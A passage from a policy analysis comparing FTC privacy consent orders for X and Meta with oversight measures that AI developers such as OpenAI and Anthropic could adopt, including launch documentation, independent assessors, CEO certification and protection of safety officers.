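In May 2026 X asked the FTC to cancel the 2022 order or end it by the close of the year. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026) argues that everyone responsible for Twitter's failures has left and that other laws already require the same protections. X says the order has cost it almost $17 million in "paperwork" and diverts engineers from innovation when X belongs to the same family of companies as xAI.

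X says its new assessor, FTI Consulting, found no material breach between May 2023 and May 2025. This is reasonable evidence that the programme recovered after 2022, although X chose which parts of the report to quote. The argument about departed staff is weaker, because the people who left in November 2022 included those running the privacy programme, and their departure was one reason the FTC became worried.

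The FTC (2026) asked for public comments on the petition in June. Privacy groups opposed it and a coalition of 12 states led by Iowa supported it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, senators pointed out that Twitter had agreed to the order five months before Musk bought the company, and that the FTC's two Republican commissioners at the time had called it an "excellent settlement". The FTC doesn't appear to have made a decision.

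The White House may now have more influence over whether the FTC enforces an order. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the commissioners' independence from the president, as Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* explained. The FTC could strictly enforce a company's order under one president and drop it under the next.

### What AI companies could borrow

The duty to record rejected safeguards would be useful in an AI launch review. Had it applied to OpenAI before GPT-4o launched in May 2024, the company's leaders would have had to write down that more testing time was an option and why they rejected it. Meta's order also requires it to keep documents that call its compliance into question, for five years. A similar rule at an AI company would preserve written objections that might otherwise disappear.

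Under Meta's order, someone outside management also receives the records. At OpenAI, Helen Toner discovered that Sam Altman had overstated the GPT-4 approvals only after she asked for the documents. Under an arrangement like Meta's, an assessor would have received the list of decisions before the directors met, and could have corrected Altman's account without him present.

Personal certification gives a chief executive a reason to ask hard questions and get written assurances from subordinates. But the order lets Zuckerberg rely solely on his own knowledge, his staff's assurances and certain summaries and incident reports. He certifies only that he isn't "aware" of a serious problem, so an executive who asks few questions could sign honestly. Zuckerberg can also sign up to 45 days after a quarter ends, so his certification for a product launched on January 1 might not arrive until mid-May.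 An AI company can replace a model within a month, so its chief executive would have to sign before each major launch instead.

Outside assessors have stronger access rights at Meta than at OpenAI, where they get only the access the company agrees to. Meta must give its assessor everything relevant that isn't legally privileged, and the assessor can't cite confidentiality to withhold documents from the FTC. EY's experience at Twitter suggests that an AI company should also have to provide enough staff and time for the work.

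OpenAI and Anthropic could easily copy the protection for compliance officers by requiring independent directors' consent to remove members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Their published rules give these roles no similar protection. Meta must get such consent for its privacy officers, but its published rules don't require it for the director who helps approve its frontier models.

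### Where the comparison breaks down

Consent orders come after a violation. Google agreed to its order in 2011, the year after it launched Buzz, and Facebook accepted its detailed reviews only after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Waiting for a violation may be tolerable for privacy, where one bad product seldom causes a catastrophe, but it would be a poor way to regulate a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Consent orders also don't cover companies that the FTC hasn't yet caught doing something wrong. Newer AI laws, such as California's, at least apply before anything has gone wrong.

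The orders also cover only privacy and security. Meta must review an AI assistant that collects people's messages, but the order wouldn't require anyone to check whether the same assistant gives dangerous advice about viruses. Privacy reviewers have an easier job in one respect, because engineers can usually tell them what data a product collects and where it goes. Nobody can write down in advance everything a new AI model will do, so a document-based review of a model would have to rely on extensive tests.

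Large penalties may not change a company's behaviour for long. The government said Facebook broke its first FTC order, and four years after the $5 billion settlement was announced, the FTC accused it of breaking the second. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about privacy. This was a state case, separate from the FTC's order, but both concerned what Meta told people about their data.

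Other critics think the orders give the FTC too much power. TechFreedom, a think tank sceptical of regulation, argues that the orders "function as quasi-regulations", because the FTC can push companies into settling and the rest of the industry then treats the terms as rules. It wants the FTC to set a consistent framework for such orders first. For AI, this is an argument for putting review duties in a law that applies to every large developer, instead of negotiating them with one company at a time.

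Paperwork should be less of a problem for AI companies if they choose carefully what to review. X's $17 million is about $4 million a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford. It also launches far fewer major models than Meta launches product changes, so people could review every major model in depth. Small updates are harder to handle. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was the kind of routine change that an automated questionnaire might have approved at once, but sending every such update to full human review would soon create the kind of backlog that Meta is using AI to clear.
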